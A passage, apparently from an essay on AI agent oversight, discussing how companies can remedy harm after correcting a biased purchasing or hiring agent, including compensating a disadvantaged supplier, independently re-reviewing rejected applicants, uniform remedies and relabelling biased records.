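Correcting the agent doesn't compensate those who lost out earlier. If A received 20 extra orders a week for half a year, B lost about 520 orders. The company can estimate that total, but it usually can't tell which orders they were. Even the earlier probe can't identify them, because some orders probably switched from A to B through ordinary variation.

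For office supplies, the company could reasonably let completed orders stand, tell B what happened and review any long-term contract that relied on the biased figures. Favouring B for the next six months would compensate it but also create a new bias, which the company should at least record as a policy.

Decisions about people need more individual attention. An employer could have a person reconsider every rejected applicant in the affected slice and period, starting with jobs that are still open. The reviewer shouldn't see the agent's recommendation and must be able to change the result. As earlier experiments showed, a reviewer who only asks whether each rejection was defensible will probably confirm most of them. Jiang and colleagues judge each past decision by the policy in force at the time, which is fairer than applying a rule that didn't exist yet. But if the old policy was itself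 the problem, the people it affected may still deserve a remedy.

When it is hard to identify who was affected, giving everyone the same remedy can be simpler. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers, including those whose sessions had worked normally. This was cheap and quick, but a small benefit for everyone would be a poor remedy for biased loan or hiring decisions, because the people harmed need new decisions.

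The records need correcting too, because the repaired agent may still read them before it makes a proposal. The company should keep the biased orders, which it may need as evidence, but label the affected period and exclude it from baselines and training data.
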